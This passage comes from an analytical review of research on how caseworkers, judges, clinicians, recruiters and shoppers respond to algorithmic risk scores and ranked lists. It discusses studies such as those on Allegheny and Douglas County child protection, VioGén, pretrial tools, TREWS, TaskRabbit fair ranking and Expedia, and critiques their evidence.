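The racial gap in Allegheny narrowed sharply in the year the county introduced the tool, then widened again. The improvement lasted only among the highest-risk reports, probably because the default for those reports kept influencing decisions after the score was no longer new. In Kentucky, however, judges returned to their old habits despite a default, perhaps because they could reject it without asking anyone.

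Another county let its staff use the score as they liked. Teams could see it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, because of a limitation in the case-management software. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They had about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking a child to a report, but their main estimates use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them. As in the Allegheny study, one author, Vaithianathan, has helped to build such tools.

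Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk children and to choose an informal assessment more often for those they did not dismiss. They found no such effect for high-risk children.

The comparison between mornings and afternoons is weaker evidence than it seems. After the score was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was 11 in both. If the score reduced investigations, some other difference between the sessions must have had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Ideally, the researchers would subtract any difference that existed before the score was introduced. The paper's abstract describes this design, but according to its discussion section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

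The finding about low-risk children comes mainly from comparing teams that opened the tool with teams that did not. Facilitators chose when to open it, perhaps more often in doubtful cases. An appendix instead compares cases by whether the score was available, which teams could not choose. In the version with the most adjustments, availability lowered the investigation rate by about 4 points for low-risk children and raised it by about 5 points for high-risk children. The effect may therefore not have been limited to low-risk cases.

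Haim and Vaithianathan also report that teams opened the tool more often over time while its effects shrank. The paper has no table comparing the early months with the later ones, so the size of the decline is unclear. They suggest that workers may have learned from the tool or begun to open it as a formality. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. If workers had learned from the tool, their decisions without the score should also have improved. A future study could check this by hiding the score again in some cases.

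Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could require investigation of high-scoring cases unless the team writes down a reason not to. They think a tool will either have little effect or need a rule to enforce its use. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, however, workers were free to ignore the score and children still seem to have benefited.

### Scores during an investigation

Some agencies use a score later, when an investigator is deciding whether a child has been maltreated. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties that had introduced scores at this stage. He compared just over a million investigations from before and after the change, matching children by county, race, sex, type of allegation and history.

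Nearly all of these counties used a tool that flags children with more than a 50 per cent predicted risk of another confirmed case within a year. A flag commonly leads the caseworker to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor to review the file separately. The tool may therefore change decisions by getting two people to examine a case more closely, even if neither trusts the score much.

After the counties adopted the tools, the rate at which investigators confirmed maltreatment was 0.8 percentage points lower. The national rate is around 20 per cent. The estimated decrease was 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 for Black children and 0.5 for white children. Only the decreases for Hispanic and Black children were statistically significant, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the tools affected the three groups differently.

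Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child to come from families receiving public assistance, and Eiermann concludes that the tools shifted state intervention towards poor families. He did not have the tools' own scores, so he built substitutes from national data. His estimates for the ten risk groups average to an increase of about 0.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the overall decrease of 0.8 points. The direction of the overall effect may therefore depend on how he matched the cases.

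Eiermann found no evidence that the tools achieved their main purpose, which was to make another confirmed case within a year less likely. The rate of such cases was 1.3 points higher after adoption, although he advises caution about treating the tools as the cause. More thorough reviews could also uncover more maltreatment, so a higher rate need not mean that more children were harmed.

### When staff almost always agree

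Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which guides how much protection the police provide. The Eticas Foundation reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers, who could raise the assigned level but not lower it, kept it in about 95 per cent of cases.

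Prison staff in Catalonia disagree even less often with their tool, RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will be violent, reoffend or break the terms of a leave permit. Its estimates inform decisions about permits and parole. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with RisCanvi in 3.2 per cent of cases.

Automation bias is one possible explanation for these figures, but officers could also agree with VioGén often without relying on it. Suppose VioGén puts 90 per cent of women in its two lowest levels, and officers working alone would do the same. Even if both chose women at random, they would agree on whether a woman belonged in those levels 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge decided some cases without seeing the PSA, so researchers could separate such agreement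 from reliance. Without a similar comparison for VioGén, the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how much officers rely on the system.

The rules also keep some disagreement out of the records, because an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it. Officers supply the answers that the software uses, so an officer who is worried about a woman can answer the questions he is unsure about in a way that raises her level. He then has no need to override the result, because it already partly reflects his own judgement.

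Deaths among women rated at low risk are another unreliable measure. The New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. If nine in ten women were rated at those levels, about half the deaths would occur among them even if their individual risk were only a ninth of the other women's. A single case may still show that an officer heard a warning and disregarded it. To find out whether this is common, an auditor would need to examine cases where the officer had evidence against the software's result, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the wrong scores in Allegheny.

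### A label that may not lead to help

Wisconsin's public schools receive predictions of which pupils are at risk of not graduating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2023), examined nearly a decade of data on this early-warning system and found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk. To test whether the risk label itself changed anything, the researchers compared pupils whose predicted risks were just above or just below a cutoff.

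The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the estimate is also consistent with no effect. A school that accepts a prediction but has no tutor or counsellor to offer will look the same as one where nobody read the label. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cutoff, and those at much higher risk might benefit more or less.

Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores. They found that information about a pupil's school and district could direct help about as efficiently, because much of the difference in graduation rates is between richer and poorer places. A district could then give extra money to struggling schools without labelling any child.

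### Who responds to a hospital alert

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so hospitals use software to alert clinicians to early signs of it. Two studies examined one such system, TREWS, in five American hospitals. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated.

Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for patient differences, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. The quicker response may not have caused this difference, because clinicians choose which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may also affect who survives.

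In a hypothetical example, half the patients have obvious signs of sepsis, half have subtle signs, and the alert changes no one's treatment.

| Signs of sepsis | Patients | Die | Confirmed quickly | Deaths among those confirmed quickly | Deaths among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 10% | 80 | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20% | 40 | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Total | 200 | 15% | 120 | 13.3% | 17.5% |

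The death rate is about 4 points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, even though the alert had no effect. Adjusting for how sick patients are removes this error only if the records show what made some cases hard to recognize. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. Busy wards can also distort the comparison, because a nurse or doctor with too many patients may be slow to answer the alert and to give every other treatment. Randomly delaying the alert for some patients would avoid these problems, though a hospital might object on ethical grounds.

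### Managers who hire against the test

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied managers' overrides in *Discretion in Hiring*. Their data came from 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

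Staff in these jobs often leave soon after the firm has paid to train them, but workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after firms introduced the test. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. If managers had mostly been using good private information, those who overrode it more often should have hired people who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistakes.

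This conclusion concerns managers who override often, and does not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager might know that an applicant lives nearby and has friends on the team, and correctly expect him to stay. A firm that banned all exceptions would lose such information, but these results suggest it would probably still gain overall. The hiring result may not carry over to child protection, because the hiring test measured something close to what the firms wanted, and this is less true of a child-protection score that predicts placement.

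### Who answers for the mistake

The hiring managers could override without a supervisor's approval, and after a poor choice the firm would usually lose some training time and have a vacancy to fill. A call screener who closes a high-risk case may have to justify the decision to her supervisor that day, and to an inquiry if the child later dies. She is much less likely to have to justify a needless investigation, just as a judge seldom has to justify needless detention. The approval rule in Allegheny adds to the pressure to investigate because it applies only to closing cases.

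VioGén's rule against lowering the risk level has the same effect. Both agencies reasonably treat missing a danger as worse than intervening needlessly, but they have built that judgment into the override procedure as well as the cutoff. If the cutoff already allows for the greater harm of a miss, making overrides harder counts that harm twice. An agency could check for this by recording the cases where staff wanted to depart from the tool but did not, which ordinary override figures leave out.

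Having to justify an override in writing can discourage staff much more when their workload is heavy. The morning teams in the western county had an average of no more than 15 minutes for each report. A justification that takes five minutes would use a third of that time, so staff will save overrides for the cases where they feel surest. They are then likely to forgo overrides based on a vague worry or an unusual detail that is hard to put into words, which may include some of the most useful private information.

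Feedback might help staff learn which of their worries are justified, but few get any. Allegheny's screeners almost never learn what happened to the families they send for investigation or turn away. The exceptions are cases in which a child dies or nearly dies, so the little feedback they receive is almost entirely about one kind of mistake.

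## Interviews and recorded meetings

A record of overrides can show that a worker closed a high-scoring case, but not why. One worker may know that the family already has a social worker. Another may think the model gives too much weight to old reports, and a third may never have looked at the score. The record looks the same in all three cases, although an agency would want to respond to each differently.

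To find out why people use a score or ranking as they do, researchers can interview them or record them while they decide. Interviews usually take place long after the decision, when people may have forgotten their reasons or may prefer to give more respectable ones. The samples are also small, and people who agree to an interview may be unusually interested in the tool. Recordings don't depend on memory, but people may behave differently when they know that researchers will listen. People in a meeting may also give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them.

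### Meetings in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. Only some of the teams could see a new risk score, because the county was randomising access to it at the time in the small trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman.

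The tool used 460 facts from child-protection and benefits records to estimate the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, and converted the result to a score from 1 to 20. Teams read about the family's history, then read the new report and discussed what to do. They looked at the score only after reaching an initial decision, typically after about ten minutes.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between less useful. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team was unsure whether to investigate, and a score of 8 didn't help them decide.

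Ignoring a middling score can be sensible. If agencies remove 6 per cent of all reported children from home within two years, and 4 per cent of those with a particular score, that score has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. This is too weak to change a decision unless the case is already close to the threshold.

But the workers also seem to have misread these scores. The scale ranks children by risk, so a score near the middle does not mean a risk near 50 per cent. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only a 35 per cent chance. The 8 that one team saw was therefore fairly reassuring. The screen showed the percentages next to the score, but workers discussed only the score.

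In the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues, supervisors responded mainly to high scores. They may have ignored mid-range scores, or they may have understood them and seen no reason to act.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a team's decision. In the first, a team planned to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. One worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the two reports in one investigation.

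We can't turn the two changes into a rate without knowing how many discussions included a score. The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions to investigate, which they took as further evidence that scores rarely changed decisions. However, the margin of error is wide enough that a ten-point difference in score could go with nearly double or nearly half the odds of investigation.

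The trial's comparison of teams with and without the score is a better test. Eiermann and colleagues report suggestive evidence from this comparison that teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk cases.

The order of discussion may have limited the score's influence. Teams had already agreed on a decision when they saw the score, and they might have felt they had to defend it. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams consulted the score after hearing the allegation, and children seem to have benefited. The two counties also differed in other ways, so the order of discussion may not explain the different results.

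### What workers thought the model knew

When a score disagreed with their decision, workers usually attributed the difference to what they saw as faults in the model. They said it relied too much on history, gave too much weight to particular facts such as parents' drinking, or lacked context. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

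Some of these criticisms were correct. The model used past records and had no information about the new allegation, so its score could not reflect an injury a child had just suffered. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw workers question a score that matched their own judgment, even though the model lacked the same information in those cases. A worker who discounts scores only when she disagrees with them will become more confident than the evidence justifies.

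Workers sometimes guessed the score before looking it up. They reasonably expected a long history with the agency to produce a high score, but they also expected a parent's criminal record to raise it. The model did not use parents' criminal records, yet one worker explained a low score by saying that the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge.

A mistake like this can lead workers to give a fact too little weight. A criminal record that the model did not use is new information, so a worker should consider it alongside the score. If she thinks the score already includes it, she may leave it out. This is the opposite of double counting, but both happen because the worker does not know what went into the score.

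The county gave workers three hours of training that did not cover the technical details, and some workers admitted that they hadn't read the materials. Workers probably learned something about how the model behaved by guessing the score, because they could check their guess at once. But they could not learn when the model was wrong without finding out what later happened to the child.

Workers can correct some of a model's errors without understanding it perfectly. Cheng and colleagues concluded that screeners in Allegheny County reduced racial disparities partly by "adjusting for the algorithm's limitations" (quoted in Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). The Douglas County transcripts suggest that workers will also sometimes adjust for limitations the algorithm does not have.

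### Judges who cite the score when it helps

A judge may also use a score to defend a decision she has already made. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, 44 per cent of those who heard bail cases there. Esthappan also interviewed lawyers and pretrial officers (the court staff who prepare the scores) and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

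These hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and judges said they relied on the score most when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he tries to work out why a score is high before deciding whether he agrees with it, but goes straight to the score if he has not had time to read the file. Judge Williams said scores were most useful when they were very high or very low, and the caseworkers in Douglas County said much the same.

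Judge Hall said he sometimes cites the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes, such as setting a bond when the victim wants the defendant locked up. Other judges said they feared releasing someone who would then appear in the news for hurting somebody. Citing a score lets a judge share the blame for such a case.

When the score did not support their decision, judges often said they were deciding "despite" it and gave another reason. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with having a tenth of a gram of crack. She rejected his high score because it reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, a defence lawyer argued for release, citing the defendant's low score. Garcia interrupted and ordered detention because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

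Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. These examples support the claim about selective use better than the claim about punishment. Judge Hall cited the score to justify leniency, and Judge Garcia rejected one score to be lenient and another to be harsh. Judge Hall's account also fits Albright's finding that recommendations in Kentucky made lenient decisions more common.

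Because judges use scores selectively, court transcripts are also a poor measure of a score's influence. If a judge has already decided to release someone and then cites the score, the score will look decisive in the transcript. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not systematically show how these habits affect release decisions.

### What judges say about their own use

A national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, found that 63 per cent of judges always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79 per cent always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16 per cent of judges often followed the recommendations without often agreeing with the scores. Some may have been reluctant to go against a recommendation, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

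In a later study, *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. Even the judges who liked the tool most said it mainly confirmed decisions they had already reached, and they thought it would be more useful to younger, less experienced colleagues. Judges in Pennsylvania told Pruss much the same about another tool, and seven of the 15 she interviewed said they sentenced better than other judges. A tool will have little effect if most judges think it is meant for other judges.

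One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right about 50 per cent of the time, the tool about 60 per cent, and the two together about 80 per cent. The researchers did not test these figures. If they were correct, a judge using the tool would be much more accurate than either alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not find such a gain on average. A judge who expects her own judgement to add 20 percentage points will naturally feel free to override the tool.

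### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 to help judges identify people who might receive an alternative to a standard sentence. Only two of the 15 judges whom Pruss interviewed regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision. She had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in the tool than most. The state sentencing commission's own analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

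The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18 using facts such as age and past convictions, but judges never see it. If the defendant's risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge order a background report. Otherwise it shows "NA". An earlier version displayed the score, but the commission removed it after critics argued that the tool would reinforce racial bias.

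Because the same words appear for low-risk and high-risk defendants, a judge can't tell from the label which kind she has. The label can affect a sentence only if she orders a report and learns something useful from it. Pruss found that judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half thought the reports were unhelpful. In some counties, the reports contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant.

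A report could also take 60 days or more to prepare. For a low-risk defendant in jail, following the advice might mean a longer wait there, the opposite of the tool's purpose. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Many judges knew little about the tool, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training. One judge did not believe the county used it and so phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

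Pruss argues that these organisational problems explain the judges' behaviour better than a general distrust of algorithms. Many of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and of four who strongly supported other risk assessments, only one regularly consulted this tool. Her interpretation is convincing for Pennsylvania, because even a judge who trusted the model completely would have had little reason to follow its advice.

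Pruss also uses the case to argue against risk assessment in criminal justice more broadly, saying that the tools are expensive and have shown little benefit. The Pennsylvania interviews are weak evidence for this, since the judges never saw a score. The trials in Colorado and Northampton County have since found benefits when staff saw a score, although those trials were in child protection.

Robson (2024) argues in *Risk Roulette* that studies focused on individual judges overlook the laws, policies and procedures that affect how judges can use a score. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the tool. If an officer changes a recommendation and the judge accepts the new one, a court could record that the judge agreed with the algorithm even though the officer had overridden it.

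### When a reason makes an override better

Judges and caseworkers often said they overrode scores because of missing context. An override can improve on the score if the missing fact predicts the outcome and the model has not already used it. In domestic violence cases, for example, judges told DeMichele and colleagues that they wanted to see victims' statements and police reports, which the PSA does not use. Context can also show that an intervention would do little good. In Douglas County, teams closed four cases because the family was already in contact with a social worker or the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

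Information that a risk score leaves out can still be a poor guide to decisions. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study relied on details such as whether a defendant had a telephone number, which did not predict misconduct very well. An agency would need to check outcomes before encouraging more overrides based on such information.

Fear of blame usually makes an override worse, because it gives the judge no information about the defendant. This fear can also make people follow a score they doubt. One Douglas County team decided to close a case but worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score".

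A judge who has not had time to read the file has good reason to override the score less often, since she has little private information to set against it. If she overrides it anyway, she may be reacting to the most striking fact in front of her, such as the charge, which judges in New York weighted too heavily according to Kleinberg and colleagues. But a judge who follows the score in a hurry is also less likely to notice when it is wrong, whereas screeners in Allegheny County seem to have noticed when their tool displayed incorrect scores.

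Some overrides reflect disagreement about which outcome matters. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that people charged with public nuisance often received very high scores because they were likely to miss court, and that the tool did not recommend releasing them. She thought this was counterproductive and was inclined to override the recommendation. Her override may be the better decision if jail would do more harm than a missed hearing and the law allows her to weigh the two. Local officials could address the disagreement by changing the rule that turns scores into recommendations.

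## How people use ranked lists

A ranking can determine the outcome for some people before anyone has formed an opinion of them. An employer who receives 200 applications in order of predicted merit may fill the job without opening most of them, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score has at least looked at the defendant's case.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the cases are. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, collected lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for small jobs, with the relevance score behind each position. In one list, the top two workers had scores of 0.7771 and 0.7764, and the third had 0.7241. The second gap was about 75 times as large as the first, but a customer who saw only the order could not know that. In another list, the scores of the first and tenth workers differed by only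 0.035.

This matters little if staff examine every case. But if an employer has time to read only the top 20 of 200 applications, the 21st applicant has no chance, even if they are almost identical to the 20th.

### Two models of attention

Position bias is the effect that a case's place in a list has on whether people choose it, apart from its quality. The simplest account of it is the examination model:

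chance chosen = chance examined × chance approved once examined.

Suppose two candidates are equally good, and an employer who reads either application approves it 60 per cent of the time. The employer always reads the application at rank one but reads the one at rank five only 20 per cent of the time. The candidate at rank one is then approved 60 per cent of the time (1 × 0.6), and the candidate at rank five 12 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.6).

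In the cascade model, the employer reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable candidate. If each candidate has a 60 per cent chance of being acceptable, the employer reaches the fifth only when the first four all fail, which happens 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4⁴). The fifth candidate's chance of getting the job is then about 1.5 per cent. If the four candidates above had only a 10 per cent chance each, the employer would reach the fifth 66 per cent of the time, and that candidate's chance of getting the job would be 39 per cent. The attention a candidate receives therefore depends on who is ranked above as well as on rank. The model suits an employer with one vacancy better than a recruiter who has to keep reading to fill a shortlist of six.

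Both models assume that position does not affect the judgement itself. But someone who trusts the ranking may view the top application more favourably, which can be sensible if the ranking uses information she doesn't have.

### Swapped search results

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first much more often. In a second round with 22 students, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked.

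The table combines students who saw Google's normal order with those who saw the top two results swapped. It counts the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two.

| Judges' rating | Clicked the first result | Clicked the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance clearly influenced the students, but they clicked the first result more often even when the second was better. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google. The cascade model could explain part of it. In the first round, students had looked at the second result before only 57 per cent of their clicks on the first, so they probably made many of the other clicks without comparing the two.

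When the researchers reversed the order of the ten results on the page, the average position of the results students clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0. If students had still clicked the same results, it would have moved to about 8.3. The actual shift was only about a quarter as large, although students looked at more results than usual.

All five researchers also worked on *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues. It used the same three orders of results and reached the same conclusion, so it adds little independent confirmation. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

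Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski later replicated the experiment with 25 German students and got a different result, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Position still influenced where students looked, but relevance now determined what they clicked. However, these students had to rate the relevance of every result after each task, which may have taught them to read more carefully. With only about eight students for each order, the experiment is also too small to show that people's habits have changed.

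### Hotels in random order

In a much larger experiment, the travel website Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches, 31 per cent of them with a random order. Although hotels at the top of a random list are no better on average than those at the bottom, customers were about 6 percentage points more likely to click a hotel in the first five positions than one below the twentieth.

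Once customers had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked. About 7 per cent of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and the estimated difference in booking rate between the top five positions and those below the twentieth was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. This fits the examination model well if opening the page counts as examining the hotel. But people who click a hotel far down the list may be keener to book, which could hide a small effect of position.

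In Expedia's usual order, by contrast, hotels near the top received more clicks and more bookings per click, because the site puts the most suitable hotels there. A researcher with only those records would overestimate the effect of position.

Ursu also found evidence that position matters because the effort of looking further down a list discourages people. Expedia sometimes placed an advertisement in the list, which pushed the hotels below it down by one place without changing their order. Customers clicked those hotels less often, even though they had no reason to think worse of them. In the 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu estimated the average cost of each position at $1.92.

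### From shoppers to professionals

An item's position in a ranked list should matter more when the person reading the list can stop early. A traveller who needs one room can stop looking at any time, and a recruiter can stop once the shortlist is full. A call screener in Allegheny County has to decide what to do about every report, so ranking the reports by risk would mainly change when she read each one. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put less effort into each application when they had a better AI, so a recruiter who trusts a ranking might stop sooner.

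The students and travellers in these experiments were choosing for themselves, and the size of the effects may be quite different for professionals. But professionals also run short of time, and software often shortens their lists. In the trial by Manz and colleagues, oncologists received a weekly list of no more than six high-risk patients, so a seventh patient with almost the same risk would have been left off.

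Screen layout can create a similar cutoff. In the study by Joachims and colleagues, students' attention dropped sharply after about the sixth result, where they usually had to scroll. They paid roughly equal attention to the remaining results on the page.

### Changing the order of candidates

Some hiring websites use "fair" ranking algorithms, which move members of an underrepresented group up the list. To test whether this changes who gets hired, Sühr and colleagues asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers. For each of three jobs, participants chose four workers in order of preference from a list of ten. Each list contained seven men and three women, and TaskRabbit's order placed the women mostly in the lower half. The fair ranking moved women up so that their share of the places near the top was closer to 42 per cent, their share of workers on the site.

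| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First choice | 10.3% women | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order greatly increased women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5 percentage points. It would therefore matter more when a customer hires one person than when a customer hires four. Averaged across the three jobs, random order alone produced more than half of the increase in first choices, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

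All ten workers fit on one screen, so participants could easily look at everyone. The researchers had told them that the ranking algorithm used each worker's full résumé, which participants could not see. The effect of the order may therefore reflect trust in the algorithm more than a lack of attention, and some of that trust was reasonable.

A higher position did not make up for a visible difference in experience. In one list, some men had completed several hundred tasks, while no woman had completed more than 141. When people chose from that list for the shopping job, the fair order raised women's share of first choices from 6.6 to only 11.5 per cent.

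Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, so that three men had the women's records and positions. In TaskRabbit's order, these men received 17.3 per cent of first choices for the moving job, compared with 10.3 per cent for the women. That gap alone is borderline evidence, but in the researchers' wider analysis participants were also less willing to choose women for moving work. Some participants said they chose workers from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance, so not every departure from the ranking was a judgement about who was best.

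### Who reaches the shortlist

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied the make-up of a shortlist separately from its order. More than 4,900 online participants each chose four of eight similar profiles to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomised the order of the profiles and each candidate's gender. When half the profiles were of women, women received about half of the recommendations in most of the 14 professions studied. They received 47 per cent of the recommendations for orthopaedic surgeons, although only 5 per cent of orthopaedic surgeons in the United States are women.

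This reflects well on the participants, but it also means that an employer with no gender preference will reproduce any imbalance in the shortlist. If an algorithm puts one woman on a list of eight, an employer who chooses four people without regard to gender will include her half the time, and women will receive 12.5 per cent of the places on average. An audit of the employer's choices would find no bias, even if the algorithm had left out many qualified women.

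Participants still favoured women for some jobs when the list was balanced. They gave women 60 per cent of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58 per cent for nannies, and the preference persisted when the researchers changed the proportion of women on the list.

### Recommendations with a racial bias

Some hiring tools mark the candidates they recommend instead of ranking them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments, including one by Peng and others in 2022, had conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce the bias in a tool's advice. Wilson and colleagues gave 528 online participants four minutes per job to choose three of five applicants. One applicant was clearly unqualified, and the other four were about equally qualified. Two of those four were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending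 on the version.

For well-paid jobs, participants chose both white applicants 49 per cent of the time when they had no recommendations. This rose to 90 per cent when the simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white applicants. When the AI had a milder bias, based on tests of real language models, participants favoured white applicants about as often as the AI did.

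The 90 per cent figure makes the effect on each applicant look larger than it was. Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose three of the other four, so they could reject only one. With the strongest bias towards white applicants, each white applicant's chance of selection rose from about 75 to 95 per cent, and each other applicant's chance fell from about 75 to 55 per cent. A real employer with more applicants per place could reject everyone the tool did not recommend, which might do more harm.

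The qualified applicants were so similar that following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and nobody could tell from a single list that the AI was biased. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a biased tool can settle close decisions, but it did not test whether people would reject a clearly better applicant on the tool's advice. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them anyway. Those who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status made stereotypical choices about 13 percentage points less often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

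### Urgent cases at the bottom of a worklist

Hospitals can use AI to rank scans by risk, so that radiologists read the most urgent first. In an invented example, a radiologist has 60 chest X-rays to read at two minutes each, and six of them show an urgent problem. If she reads them in order of arrival, an urgent patient waits 59 minutes on average.

Now suppose an AI system moves 12 X-rays to the top of the list, including five of the six urgent ones. Those five patients wait 11 minutes on average. The sixth urgent X-ray is among the other 48, so that patient can expect to wait 71 minutes.

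| | Order of arrival | AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Five urgent patients the AI flags | 59 minutes | 11 minutes |
| One urgent patient the AI misses | 59 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Average for all six | 59 minutes | 21 minutes |

The average wait for urgent patients falls by almost two thirds, but the patient the AI missed waits longer, and a hospital that measured only the average would not notice. Her wait could become much longer in practice, because new scans keep arriving and each one the AI flags goes ahead of hers. A hospital could limit the danger by moving any scan to the top once it has waited for a set time, though this would briefly delay the flagged patients.

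This calculation assumes that the radiologist reads every scan equally well. But she may read scans low on the list less carefully because she expects to find little in them, so the missed patient could face a higher risk of a wrong diagnosis as well as a longer wait.

### Cases that nobody examines

The radiologist will eventually read the missed patient's scan and can discover the AI's error. An employer who reads only the top 20 of 200 applications and hires good people from them will conclude that the ranking works, but would have the same experience whether the other 180 applicants included nobody suitable or 30 excellent people.

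This is harder to correct than the selective labels problem in courts, where researchers can compare lenient and strict judges. If every recruiter starts at the top of the same ranking, researchers who compare recruiters learn nothing about the applicants whom no recruiter reached.

People's choices provide some evidence about the items they passed over. If someone clicks the third search result without clicking the first two, they probably saw all three and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that such inferences matched judges' preferences about 81 per cent of the time in the first round of their study. But a click on the third result is no evidence about the eighth, which the person probably never saw.

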